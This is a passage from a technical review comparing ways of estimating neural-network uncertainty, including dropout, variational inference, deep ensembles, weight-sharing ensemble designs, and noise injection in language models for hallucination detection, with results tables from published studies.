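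### The deep ensemble equivalent

Even a fair difference in log loss is hard to interpret, because 0.03 nats may be a lot on one dataset and little on another. Ashukha and colleagues converted it into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well after temperature scaling, with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers. Suppose deep ensembles had these scores on some dataset:

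| Networks in the deep ensemble | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.40 |

*Invented figures.*

If averaging 50 runs of a noisy network gives a log loss of 0.47, halfway between the losses of one network and an ensemble of two, the noisy network's DEE is 1.5. A log loss of 0.41 would give a DEE of 4.

The lowest possible DEE is 1, so a noisy network with a log loss of 0.55 gets a DEE of 1.0 even though it is worse than a single ordinary network. Low scores also look worse than they are, because the first few networks bring most of the benefit. In this example, a DEE of 2 corresponds to 60% of the improvement from five networks.

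### What dropout and variational inference scored

Ashukha and colleagues used four convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. To build the scale, they trained 128 ordinary networks for each design on each CIFAR dataset, and 50 for ImageNet. They tested Monte Carlo dropout on only two designs. Their version of variational inference learned a normal distribution for every weight. For a single input, sampling weights from these distributions acts much like adding noise to the hidden units.

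| Network and data | DEE, dropout | DEE, variational inference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | not tested | 1.5 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | not tested | 1.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | not tested | 1.5 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | not tested | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | not tested | 1.2 |

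*With 100 samples on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet.*

A hundred dropout runs were worth at most one and a half separately trained networks. More runs would hardly have helped, since the WideResNet's deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) on CIFAR-100 rose only from 1.3 after five runs to 1.4 after ten and 1.5 after fifty. Ashukha and colleagues say this limit arises because methods like dropout sample from one mode, whereas separate training reaches several.

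The VGG16 results also bear on the sceptics' claim that noise matters only in training. All the VGG16 networks were trained with dropout, including those used as single models with the noise off. When each method had its own temperature, sampling made practically no difference to log loss. The single model and the average of 100 noisy runs both scored 0.223 on CIFAR-10, and they scored 1.087 and 1.084 respectively on CIFAR-100.

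Variational inference did benefit from sampling. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, one random draw of the weights had a log loss of 1.004, much worse than an ordinary network's 0.797, but averaging the predictions from 100 draws reduced it to 0.685. To prevent underfitting on CIFAR, Ashukha and colleagues weakened the penalty for departing from the prior to a ten-thousandth of its normal size or less, so the noise can stay small during training. Stronger noise might have made sampling more or less beneficial.

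Dropout modestly improved the predicted probabilities, more than it improved accuracy. The WideResNet misclassified 19.2% of CIFAR-100 images with 100 dropout runs and 19.3% as a single ordinary network, compared with 15.8% for an ensemble of 100. None of these tests included a variational information bottleneck, so the study provides no DEE for one.

### Averaging over altered images

Test-time augmentation is a simpler way to get varied predictions from one network, because it changes the input and not the network. The user randomly crops or flips the image several times, runs the network on each version and averages the predictions. This requires no extra training, since image networks usually train on such altered copies already. Ashukha and colleagues added it to every method, giving each run its own random alteration so that the number of runs stayed the same.

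| Method on ImageNet, 50 runs | Log loss, standard crop | Log loss, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.938 | 0.805 |
| Variational inference | 0.920 | 0.805 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.788 | 0.739 |

With altered images, the network with noisy weights was no better than the ordinary one. The ordinary network, run on 50 versions of each image, matched ten separate networks that each saw the standard crop. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, dropout's advantage over a single network shrank from 0.046 nats to 0.015. Test-time augmentation is therefore a hard baseline for internal noise to beat, and most papers on such noise leave it out.

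Test-time augmentation can also make predictions worse. ImageNet crops can be severe, and with only five runs they raised the deep ensemble's log loss from 0.823 to 0.855. With more runs, they improved the ensemble only after temperature scaling. Without it, accuracy rose but log loss worsened, which could have led researchers to reject a useful method. More recently, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for such comparisons, found that test-time augmentation cut a pretrained vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.7% to 75.1% and raised its ECE from 1% to 24%. The choice of image alterations may explain why the two studies' results differ.

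### When the inputs shift

DEE scores come from test images that resemble the training images, and temperature scaling is less reliable on images that don't. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They compared ensembles of 10 networks with 128 runs of a dropout network, using 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet.

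| Corrupted images | Single network | Single, temperature-scaled | Dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median log loss | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10, median ECE | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper-quartile ECE | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median log loss | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| ImageNet, median ECE | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
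| ImageNet, upper-quartile ECE | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, dropout improved log loss over an untreated single network by three-quarters as much as the ensemble did. Compared with a temperature-scaled network, which is the fairer baseline, dropout achieved a little under half of the ensemble's improvement. Dropout was as well calibrated as the ensemble under typical corruption, but hardly better than temperature scaling under the corruptions that hurt calibration most.

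The ImageNet results show how ECE can be misleading. Dropout had less than half the ECE of the untreated network but a worse log loss, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely even though its predictions were less informative. Ovadia and colleagues had tuned each method's settings on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so a better dropout rate might have helped.

They also tried dropout only before the last layer, where sampling takes little compute. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it had almost no effect, with a median ECE of 13.6% and a log loss of 1.086. On ImageNet it improved calibration somewhat. Other methods that add noise late, such as a bottleneck, may have the same weakness, although a bottleneck also learns how much noise to give each input.

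Ensembles were also best on news articles and bacterial DNA, but not always on online adverts. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on 37 million advert records to predict whether people would click, then simulated change in the data by replacing categories with random ones. Ensembles had a better Brier score, a squared-error measure of the predicted probabilities, until the replacement rate passed 60%, after which dropout scored better. Temperature scaling made the single network worse, raising its median log loss from 0.788 to 0.829.

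Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks to check whether the ensembles did better merely because they had more weights. Under medium and heavy corruption, this improved neither accuracy nor calibration. The result may be compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding that larger single networks can reproduce an ensemble's benefits, despite the apparent conflict. Doubling the filters only about quadruples the weights, while an ensemble of 10 has ten times as many, and Abe and colleagues compared models that performed equally well on familiar images.

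### Adding noise to an ensemble

Fort and colleagues found that noise added after training improves an ensemble. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) tested the combination of noise and ensembling, using networks trained with dropout to detect sight-threatening disease in photographs of retinas. In their simulated clinic, the images with the most uncertain predictions go to a doctor and the model classifies the rest. The researchers trained the networks on 35,126 images and tested them on images from the same source and on an Indian dataset taken with different equipment.

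| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, most certain half | Accuracy, Indian data | Accuracy, most certain half of Indian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout network, noise off | 84.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% |

These results are some of the best evidence that sampling itself can help. The first two rows use the same trained networks, so the gain from 86.1% to 91.3% can't come from training with noise. Temperature scaling couldn't have produced it either, because in a two-class problem a single temperature never changes which predictions are most certain. Since all the methods were about equally accurate before referrals, the comparison largely avoids the problem with error detection described above.

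Sampling did not help the VGG16 networks on CIFAR. Those networks had dropout only around their last few layers, so where the noise enters may matter.

Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble scored too closely to tell which was better. Combining them gave the best score on every measure in the table, though the lead was often within the error bars. Filos and colleagues didn't report how many networks their ensembles contained, so it is hard to judge how much training the extra accuracy required. Filos's coauthors included Gal, who helped introduce Monte Carlo dropout.

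Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, instead judged the combination by how closely it matched Bayesian inference. Their reference came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs so much computation that few researchers can run it on an image network. They trained 50 dropout networks and 50 ordinary ones, all with the same 20-layer design as the reference, and ran each network once per image.

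| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Log loss, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Same answer as reference, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.7% | 0.307 | 5.9% | 100% | 71.1% |
| 50 ordinary networks | 88.8% | 0.339 | 2.8% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| 50 dropout networks | 90.8% | 0.301 | 5.7% | 94.1% | 76.3% |

The dropout networks were closer to the reference throughout. This improved their accuracy and log loss on familiar images, and raised their detection of out-of-distribution inputs from 83.7% to 85.5%. It also made them less accurate on corrupted images, because the reference itself performs poorly on those. Being more Bayesian therefore does not always make a network more reliable. Balabanov and colleagues also chose the dropout rates to match the reference, which gave their method an advantage.

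Running each dropout network several times instead of once changed the results only slightly. So most of the gain over ordinary networks must have come from training with dropout, and the variety must have come from having 50 networks. These results fit the sceptics' view better than the retina results do.

### Pretrained models

Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch. People now usually fine-tune a large pretrained model instead, which could change the ranking. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, compared dropout with deep ensembles on several such models. Each cell gives results for a single model, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble, in that order.

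| Task and pretrained model | Networks in ensemble | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, DINO | 4 | 86.3 / 76.6 / 91.5 | 3.9 / 4.4 / 0.9 | 0.56 / 0.92 / 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, DINO | 4 | 82.1 / 78.6 / 85.4 | 6.2 / 5.3 / 3.9 | 0.65 / 0.74 / 0.50 |
| Textures, DINOv2 | 4 | 60.2 / 53.1 / 65.4 | 11.6 / 9.2 / 7.6 | 1.56 / 1.76 / 1.32 |
| Pet breeds, DINOv2 | 4 | 81.4 / 25.9 / 89.2 | 8.6 / 6.1 / 13.3 | 0.61 / 2.53 / 0.43 |
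| Film reviews, BERT | 8 | 92.5 / 84.9 / 93.2 | 6.4 / 6.1 / 4.7 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.23 |
| Multiple-choice questions, LLaMA-2-7B | 3 | 84.7 / 85.0 / 85.8 | 13.4 / 12.4 / 9.9 | 1.26 / 1.11 / 0.83 |

The ensemble had the best accuracy and log loss every time, and adding dropout to a single model usually made both worse. Dropout was also slightly worse than the single model at detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 76.6% for the single model, 75.0% for dropout and 79.2% for the ensemble. On pet breeds, dropout had the lowest ECE of the three but got three-quarters of the answers wrong, which is another reason not to rank methods by ECE.

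These results probably overstate the case against noise. Training on the pet photographs lasted only about 200 steps, which gave the pretrained model little time to adapt to having its units switched off. The fine-tuning method mattered more than ensembling did. On textures, a single model reached 78.4% when Turkoglu and colleagues froze most of the structure of its weight matrices and trained only a set of scaling factors, while the ordinary deep ensemble reached 65.4%. The comparison also doesn't include temperature scaling for these methods. A fitted temperature might have removed much of the gap in log loss on the LLaMA questions, where accuracy barely differed.

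Lafage and colleagues applied temperature scaling to vision transformers that they pretrained and fine-tuned from three different random seeds. On ImageNet, an ensemble of all three raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% and lowered the log loss from 0.71 to 0.65, both before and after scaling. Before scaling, the ensemble was less well calibrated than a single model, with an ECE of 3% against 1%, perhaps because averaging made already well-calibrated predictions too cautious. After scaling, both had an ECE of 1%. Scaling also reduced the ensemble's advantage in detecting images very different from the training data, from 1.3 points of AUROC to 0.7. An ensemble of well-calibrated pretrained models therefore mainly improves accuracy.

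That experiment didn't include dropout, but Lafage and colleagues tested dropout on networks that label each pixel of a driving scene. Ten dropout runs harmed the predictions, reducing the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 71.6% to 68.8% and tripling the ECE. But they improved the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection from 81.3% to 83.2%, most of the way to the 84.0% of four separate networks.

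Other recent comparisons mostly agree. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that deep ensembles were best on CIFAR-10 for accuracy, calibration and detection, and that dropout was still better than a single network. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) found dropout networks less well calibrated than ten separate networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), which measured how well the spread of predictions tracked their errors, is an exception. An ensemble of five did better under strong shift, but dropout was more dependable when the ensemble's members had converged to similar answers, because dropout still produces some spread.

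### Equal computation

With the same computation per prediction, separate networks do much better than noise in most of these tests. Ten dropout runs of the WideResNet take about as much computation as running ten networks once each, but on CIFAR-100 they were worth only 1.4 networks. Noise added late in the network takes much less computation to sample, but late dropout gained little on CIFAR-10 in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

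The comparison changes when noise and ensembles get the same amount of training. Ashukha and colleagues trained their dropout WideResNets for 400 passes through the data and ordinary ones for 300. Dropout therefore took a third more training and was worth 1.4 to 1.5 networks, roughly what a deep ensemble would give for the same training. Variational inference also took 400 passes on CIFAR and had a DEE of between 1.3 and 2.6, which is about as good as a deep ensemble with equal training, and sometimes better. Someone who can do only one training run, or store only one network, loses little by using noise.

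Fine-tuning weakens this argument, because the compute-intensive pretraining happens once and each extra ensemble member needs only a short training run. Storage then becomes the main obstacle, since even three copies of a model with billions of weights may be too many to store.

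## Designs between internal noise and a full ensemble

Dropout draws new masks for every training example, so no single mask is trained repeatedly, and every unit has to work with any combination of the others. In a deep ensemble, each member keeps its own weights throughout training, and the members differ from the start. Several designs, including the epinet with its shared random index, are intended to give one network persistent, different members that share most of its weights.

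### Fixed masks instead of random ones

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced dropout's endless supply of random masks with a small fixed set:

1. Choose the number of masks N, the number of units M that each mask keeps on, and a scale S of at least 1.
2. For each mask, take M × S positions and switch on M of them at random. Delete any position that no mask uses.
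3. Give the layer one unit for each remaining position.
4. For each training example, pick one of the N masks and zero the units that it leaves off.
5. For a new input, run the network once with each mask and average the predictions.

The scale S controls how much the masks overlap. Two masks of M units each share M/S units on average and together cover 2M − M/S, so they share about 1/(2S − 1) of the units they cover. With M = 100 and S = 2, that is 50 units out of 150, or a third. If S = 1, all the masks are identical and the model is a single network. As S grows, the overlap shrinks towards zero and each mask has its own subnetwork, as in a deep ensemble. Increasing the number of masks, N, makes the model more like dropout with a drop rate of 1 − 1/S, because training rarely uses the same mask twice.

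Durasov and colleagues compared four masks with four dropout runs and four separate networks on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Relative size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89% | 6% | 91% | 1 | 10 min |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90% | 1% | 92% | 1 | 12 min |
| Masksembles | 92% | 1% | 94% | 2.3 | 16 min |
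| Deep ensemble | 92% | 1% | 94% | 4 | 40 min |

Masksembles matched the ensemble with less than half the training time. Well-tuned dropout was equally well calibrated, and the fixed masks added only two points of accuracy and two of AUROC. The Masksembles network also had 2.3 times as many weights as the dropout network. The paper has no dropout network of that size, so the extra weights may explain some of the gain.

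The same problem affects their test of the whole range. When they raised S and kept M fixed, accuracy, calibration and detection all moved gradually from the single network's level to the ensemble's, but the network also grew. In their ImageNet test with a ResNet-50, they avoided this by keeping the total size fixed, although this left each mask with fewer units.

| Method | Mask overlap | Accuracy | ECE | Training time |
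|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 71% | 7% | 50 h |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 72% | 3% | 55 h |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 71% | 2% | 60 h |
| Masksembles | 0.2 | 70% | 2% | 70 h |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 69% | 3% | 80 h |
| Deep ensemble of four | – | 74% | 2% | 200 h |

At a fixed size, reducing the overlap between masks slightly improved calibration and lowered accuracy. Most of the calibration gain was present at 70% overlap, so it didn't require very different members. Temperature scaling might have improved calibration as much. The ensemble was still more accurate, an advantage that temperature scaling can't provide.

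### A separate scaling for each member

Masksembles multiplies each unit by 0 or 1. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, let each member learn its own multipliers instead. All members share a weight matrix W, and member i has a vector rᵢ that scales the layer's inputs and a vector sᵢ that scales its outputs. The member's weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. If a shared weight is 0.5 and a member scales that input by 2 and that output by −1, the member's weight is −1. The computer never has to build Wᵢ. It scales the inputs, multiplies by W and scales the results, so all the members can run side by side.

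*FiLM-Ensemble* (Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues, 2022) gives each member its own scale γ and shift β after every batch normalisation layer, so a hidden value h becomes γh + β. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) builds on BatchEnsemble. Each network learns a distribution for every entry of BatchEnsemble's scalings r and s, and draws fresh values for each prediction. The paper used four sets of these distributions, so each network has four persistent members with noise around each.

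For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and four members, the designs need the following numbers of parameters, leaving out biases:

| Design | Parameters specific to members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | none | 1,000,000 |
| Masksembles, same layer width | none, since the masks are fixed | 1,000,000 |
| FiLM-Ensemble | 4 × (1,000 scales + 1,000 shifts) | 1,008,000 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4 × (1,000 + 1,000 scalings) | 1,008,000 |
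| Rank-1 Bayesian network | 4 × 2,000 scalings, each with a centre and a spread | 1,016,000 |
| Deep ensemble | 4 × 1,000,000 weights | 4,000,000 |

These designs save storage but not much arithmetic. With 16 members on a ResNet-18, FiLM-Ensemble needed 8.9 billion multiplications and additions per image, about the same as 16 separate networks. It was still faster, taking 5.7 milliseconds instead of 29, because the members ran in parallel on one processor. Training time may not fall much either. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports that a BatchEnsemble of four took 61 minutes to train when every member trained on every example, compared with 75 minutes for four separate networks and 15 for one.

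### Whether the scaled members really differ

In Wen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble was 80.3% accurate, compared with 78.3% for a single network, 78.9% for dropout and 81.0% for a deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble thus achieved about three-quarters of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain over the single network, although it trained for 50% more passes than the single network. Its calibration improved much less than the deep ensemble's, with an expected calibration error of 8.9%, compared with 9.3% for the single network and 6.8% for the deep ensemble.

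They also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 to see whether disagreement grew when data were scarce. With half the data or less, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as much as the separate networks in a deep ensemble. Dropout's samples disagreed by the same amount whether the network trained on all the data, half or a fifth. With a tenth of the data, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble were both 76.8% accurate, compared with 71.3% for dropout.

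*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) retested BatchEnsemble and found almost no disagreement among its members. On CIFAR-10, its log loss was 0.230, close to the single network's 0.237 and far from the deep ensemble's 0.152. On pictures of house numbers, its members' disagreement was 0.010 nats, compared with 0.277 for separate networks. Even dropout switched on only after training produced 0.122. In small networks that classify digits, the members' weights were nearly identical. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this to the gradient that all members share, which overwhelms their small individual scalings.

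Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on tabular data and time series. With small networks and ten members, BatchEnsemble generally matched a deep ensemble and beat dropout. In one test, they held extreme values in Californian housing records out of training and put them in the test set. The prediction error was about 0.18 for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, but 0.54 for dropout and a single network. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that weight sharing in convolutional networks makes it hard for members to diverge, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on digits, where the network had no convolutions.

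The starting values may be part of the explanation. Wen and colleagues and Blørstad and colleagues started each scaling at +1 or −1 at random, so any two members began with almost unrelated weights. The 2026 retest drew the scalings from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. This gives two members' starting weights an expected cosine similarity of about 1/1.25², or 0.64, where 1 means they point in the same direction. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) also treats this choice as important for BatchEnsemble's performance. The explanation given in the retest is that Wen and colleagues used larger networks and trained them for longer, which could also matter.

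FiLM-Ensemble draws its initial scales uniformly from a range centred on zero, so its members also start with unrelated scales. On CIFAR-10, pairs of members predicted different classes for 6.9% to 9.2% of test images, depending on the number of members, compared with 6.8% for separate networks. The FiLM-Ensemble paper compares the method with other designs on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and four members.

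| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 78.0% | 4.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 6.4% |
| Masksembles | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.7% | 5.2% |
| FiLM-Ensemble | 79.4% | 3.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 81.6% | 4.1% |

FiLM-Ensemble achieved about 40% of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy and had the lowest ECE. Masksembles did far worse than a single network, despite its success on CIFAR-10. FiLM-Ensemble was best at recognising retinal photographs from a different source, with an AUROC of 79.9%, compared with at most 78.2% for a deep ensemble and 68.4% for a single network. But on CIFAR-10 it was less accurate than a deep ensemble at every size tested, even though its members disagreed more. High disagreement between members therefore doesn't make their average as good as that of separately trained networks.

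### The comparison at equal cost

A deep ensemble can use smaller networks. Halving a network's width cuts its number of weights and its computation to about a quarter, so four half-width networks need about as much storage and computation as one full-width network. Dusenberry and colleagues tested such an ensemble of wide residual networks on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Weights | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Log loss, corrupted images |
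|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 36.5M | 79.8% | 0.875 | 8.5% | 2.70 |
| BatchEnsemble | 36.6M | 81.5% | 0.734 | 3.3% | 2.49 |
| Rank-1, normal noise | 36.6M | 81.3% | 0.692 | 1.8% | 2.24 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy noise | 36.6M | 82.4% | 0.689 | 1.2% | 2.04 |
| Four half-width networks | 36.7M | 81.5% | 0.694 | 1.7% | 2.19 |
| Four full-width networks | 146M | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.1% | 2.27 |

The half-width ensemble was as accurate as BatchEnsemble and had a clearly better log loss. It roughly tied with the rank-1 network with normal noise, which runs a full-width network four times per prediction. Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces very large values, gave better accuracy and held up better on corrupted images, but it needed about 16 full-width runs because it drew four samples from each member. On CIFAR-10, the half-width ensemble had a lower log loss (0.115) than the rank-1 network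 with either normal noise (0.128) or Cauchy noise (0.120). Dusenberry and colleagues overstate these results when they say their method beats ensembles of equal size by a significant margin on CIFAR-100.

In Wen and colleagues' own test with equal storage, BatchEnsemble was 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.1% for four small networks. They shrank those networks by cutting the depth from 32 layers to 14, which may harm accuracy more than halving the width does. If storage and computation are both limited, an ensemble of narrow networks is therefore a strong and simple alternative to these designs. Shared weights are more attractive when storage is the main limit and the processor has spare capacity to run several members at once.

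### Pushing the members' codes apart

The designs above rely on starting values or masks to make members differ, whereas Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity inducing Information Bottleneck in Model Ensembles*, added a training objective to do this. One noise-free encoder processes the image and passes its features to several branches. Each branch turns the features into its own distribution over codes, draws a code and decodes it into a prediction. As in an ordinary VIB model, the branches are trained to predict the label while keeping their codes close to a standard normal distribution.

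Another network, the discriminator, receives two codes and estimates whether they come from the same distribution. Training rewards the branches when the discriminator can tell apart codes from different branches but not codes from the same branch. The discriminator trains against the branches, which pushes them to separate their codes further. The pull towards the standard normal distribution limits this separation.

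Branches with different codes can still make the same predictions. Suppose one branch produces another's codes with every sign reversed, and its decoder reverses them back. The discriminator could often tell the two branches' codes apart, but their predictions would be identical. The branches' separate log losses do not prevent this.

Even so, the method outperformed a deep ensemble in the paper's tests. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 87.6% against the ensemble's 84.6% on cropped ImageNet photographs, 82.5% against 80.5% on shrunken ones, and 86.6% against 77.1% on random noise. On digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, its accuracy was 88.9% against 87.1%. It was also more accurate than both dropout and the deep ensemble on several ordinary image datasets, and its advantage was larger when training labels were scarce.

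These results are promising but don't establish that the adversarial term caused the improvement. Sinha and colleagues did not test the same branches without it, so the gain could come from the bottleneck or the shared encoder. They reported neither log loss nor ECE, and compared their method with dropout only on accuracy. To detect unfamiliar images, they checked each member's confidence against a threshold and took a majority vote, whereas deep ensembles normally use the averaged probabilities.

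### What persistence and difference contribute

Experiments that change one ingredient at a time give better evidence about causes than comparisons between whole methods.

- **Number of persistent members.** Dusenberry and colleagues varied the number of members in their rank-1 networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy, log loss and ECE all improved as it rose from one to eight. They got worse at 16, possibly because memory limits left fewer distinct images in each training step.
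- **Different starting points.** On a DNA classification task, widening the range of FiLM-Ensemble's starting scales clearly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than 0.25 points. As the range shrinks towards zero, the members become a single model.
- **Noise around each member.** On CIFAR-100, replacing BatchEnsemble's fixed scalings with normal noise lowered the log loss from 0.734 to 0.692 but did not raise accuracy. The improvement was therefore in the network's confidence, and temperature scaling might have provided some of it.
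- **Where the members differ.** Blørstad and colleagues gave a ten-layer network separate scalings only in its last few layers. It did significantly worse when fewer than eight layers had them. Their test used an artificial function, but it suggests that members that share most of their layers, as Sinha's do, may lose some of the benefit.

Dusenberry and colleagues trained one version of their network on the log loss of the members' averaged prediction, which rewards the members for predicting well together, and another on the average of their individual log losses. Both versions fitted the training data equally well, but the first did worse on test images, and so did its individual members. Persistent members seem to need different starting points more than they need an objective that lets them depend on one another.

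### Pretrained models

Fine-tuning makes it harder to give ensemble members different initial values. Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues warned in 2022 that designs like FiLM-Ensemble rely on variation between members, which may shrink if they all start from similar pretrained values.

Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) proposed the Singular Value Ensemble, which splits each pretrained weight matrix into a set of fixed patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The ensemble's members share the patterns, but each learns its own singular values. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, each member learns 1,000 numbers, so four members learn 4,000. LoRA-Ensemble, which gives each member its own low-rank addition to the weights, needs 2,000 numbers per member for each unit of rank, so four members with rank 8 need 64,000.

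Turkoglu and colleagues report state-of-the-art calibration and strong accuracy for the Singular Value Ensemble. This is some evidence that ensemble members that share weights can work in pretrained models, but part of the benefit may come from training so few parameters. To measure what the extra members add, one would have to compare the ensemble with a single model fine-tuned in the same way, after temperature scaling.

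## Noise in the hidden states of large language models

Most of the experiments so far used networks that a researcher can afford to train several times. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large language model even once, let alone the several times a deep ensemble requires. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) call both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout computationally impractical for models with billions of parameters. If noise inside one network could replace separate training, it would save the most computation for models of this size.

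The usual goal of this research is to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Researchers ask a model the same question several times and treat variation among its answers as a warning sign.

### Three sources of variation

A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It passes hidden states through a stack of layers, and the last hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, called the MLP.

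The simplest way to get varied answers is to sample tokens at random from the model's next-token probabilities, which leaves the network unchanged. Adding noise to the hidden states changes those probabilities. A third option is to fine-tune several adapters (small sets of added weights) on one frozen pretrained model and collect an answer from each.

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common but, as *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) points out, never changes which token ranks first, whereas noise in the network can change the ranking.

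A set of answers may not show where the variation came from. Suppose one model gives the answer "1912" a probability of 50% on every run, while a noisy model gives it 90% on half its runs and 10% on the rest. With one sampled answer per run, "1912" makes up about half the answers in both cases. Measuring disagreement between noisy runs requires the probabilities from each run, or several answers sampled under the same noise.

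The entropy split also requires a probability distribution over the model's parameters. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, note that this distribution is hard to approximate for language models, because they have so many parameters and outsiders often can't access those parameters.

### Adding noise to a finished model

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, proposed a method that needs no training:

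1. Draw a vector of random numbers, each uniform between 0 and α.
2. Add this vector to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers, using the same vector in every chosen layer and for every token of the answer.
3. Generate an answer by sampling tokens at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat with a new vector until there are ten answers.
5. Compute the entropy of the final answers, ignoring the reasoning that led to them.

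The answer entropy is 0.61 nats if seven of the ten answers to a maths problem are 3 and the other three are 4, and zero if all ten agree. Liu and colleagues counted exact matches for numerical and multiple-choice questions, but grouped free-form answers with similar meanings before counting them.

They chose α for each model and dataset from six values between 0.01 and 0.11, using validation questions. A question counted as a hallucination if the most common of the ten answers was wrong. The table shows how well answer entropy identified these questions, first with token sampling alone and then with noise added. GSM8K contains school maths problems, CSQA multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA trivia questions.

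| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4% → 57.1% | 59.0% → 61.7% | 68.7% → 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5% → 82.7% | 70.7% → 72.8% | 77.4% → 78.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.1% → 76.6% | 82.0% → 82.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% → 78.5% | 76.5% → 79.6% | 75.9% → 77.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.6% → 76.1% | 70.6% → 71.6% | 74.0% → 75.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2% → 79.3% | 67.6% → 69.1% | 73.4% → 75.1% |

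*Scores are AUROC.*

The average gain was 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains were larger on GSM8K and CSQA because the models reasoned in several steps, which let the effects of the noise accumulate. Each method's AUROC is for detecting its own errors, so comparisons can be misleading if the methods differ in accuracy. In the case they examined most closely, Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, accuracy hardly changed, from 23.6% without noise to 24.1% with it.

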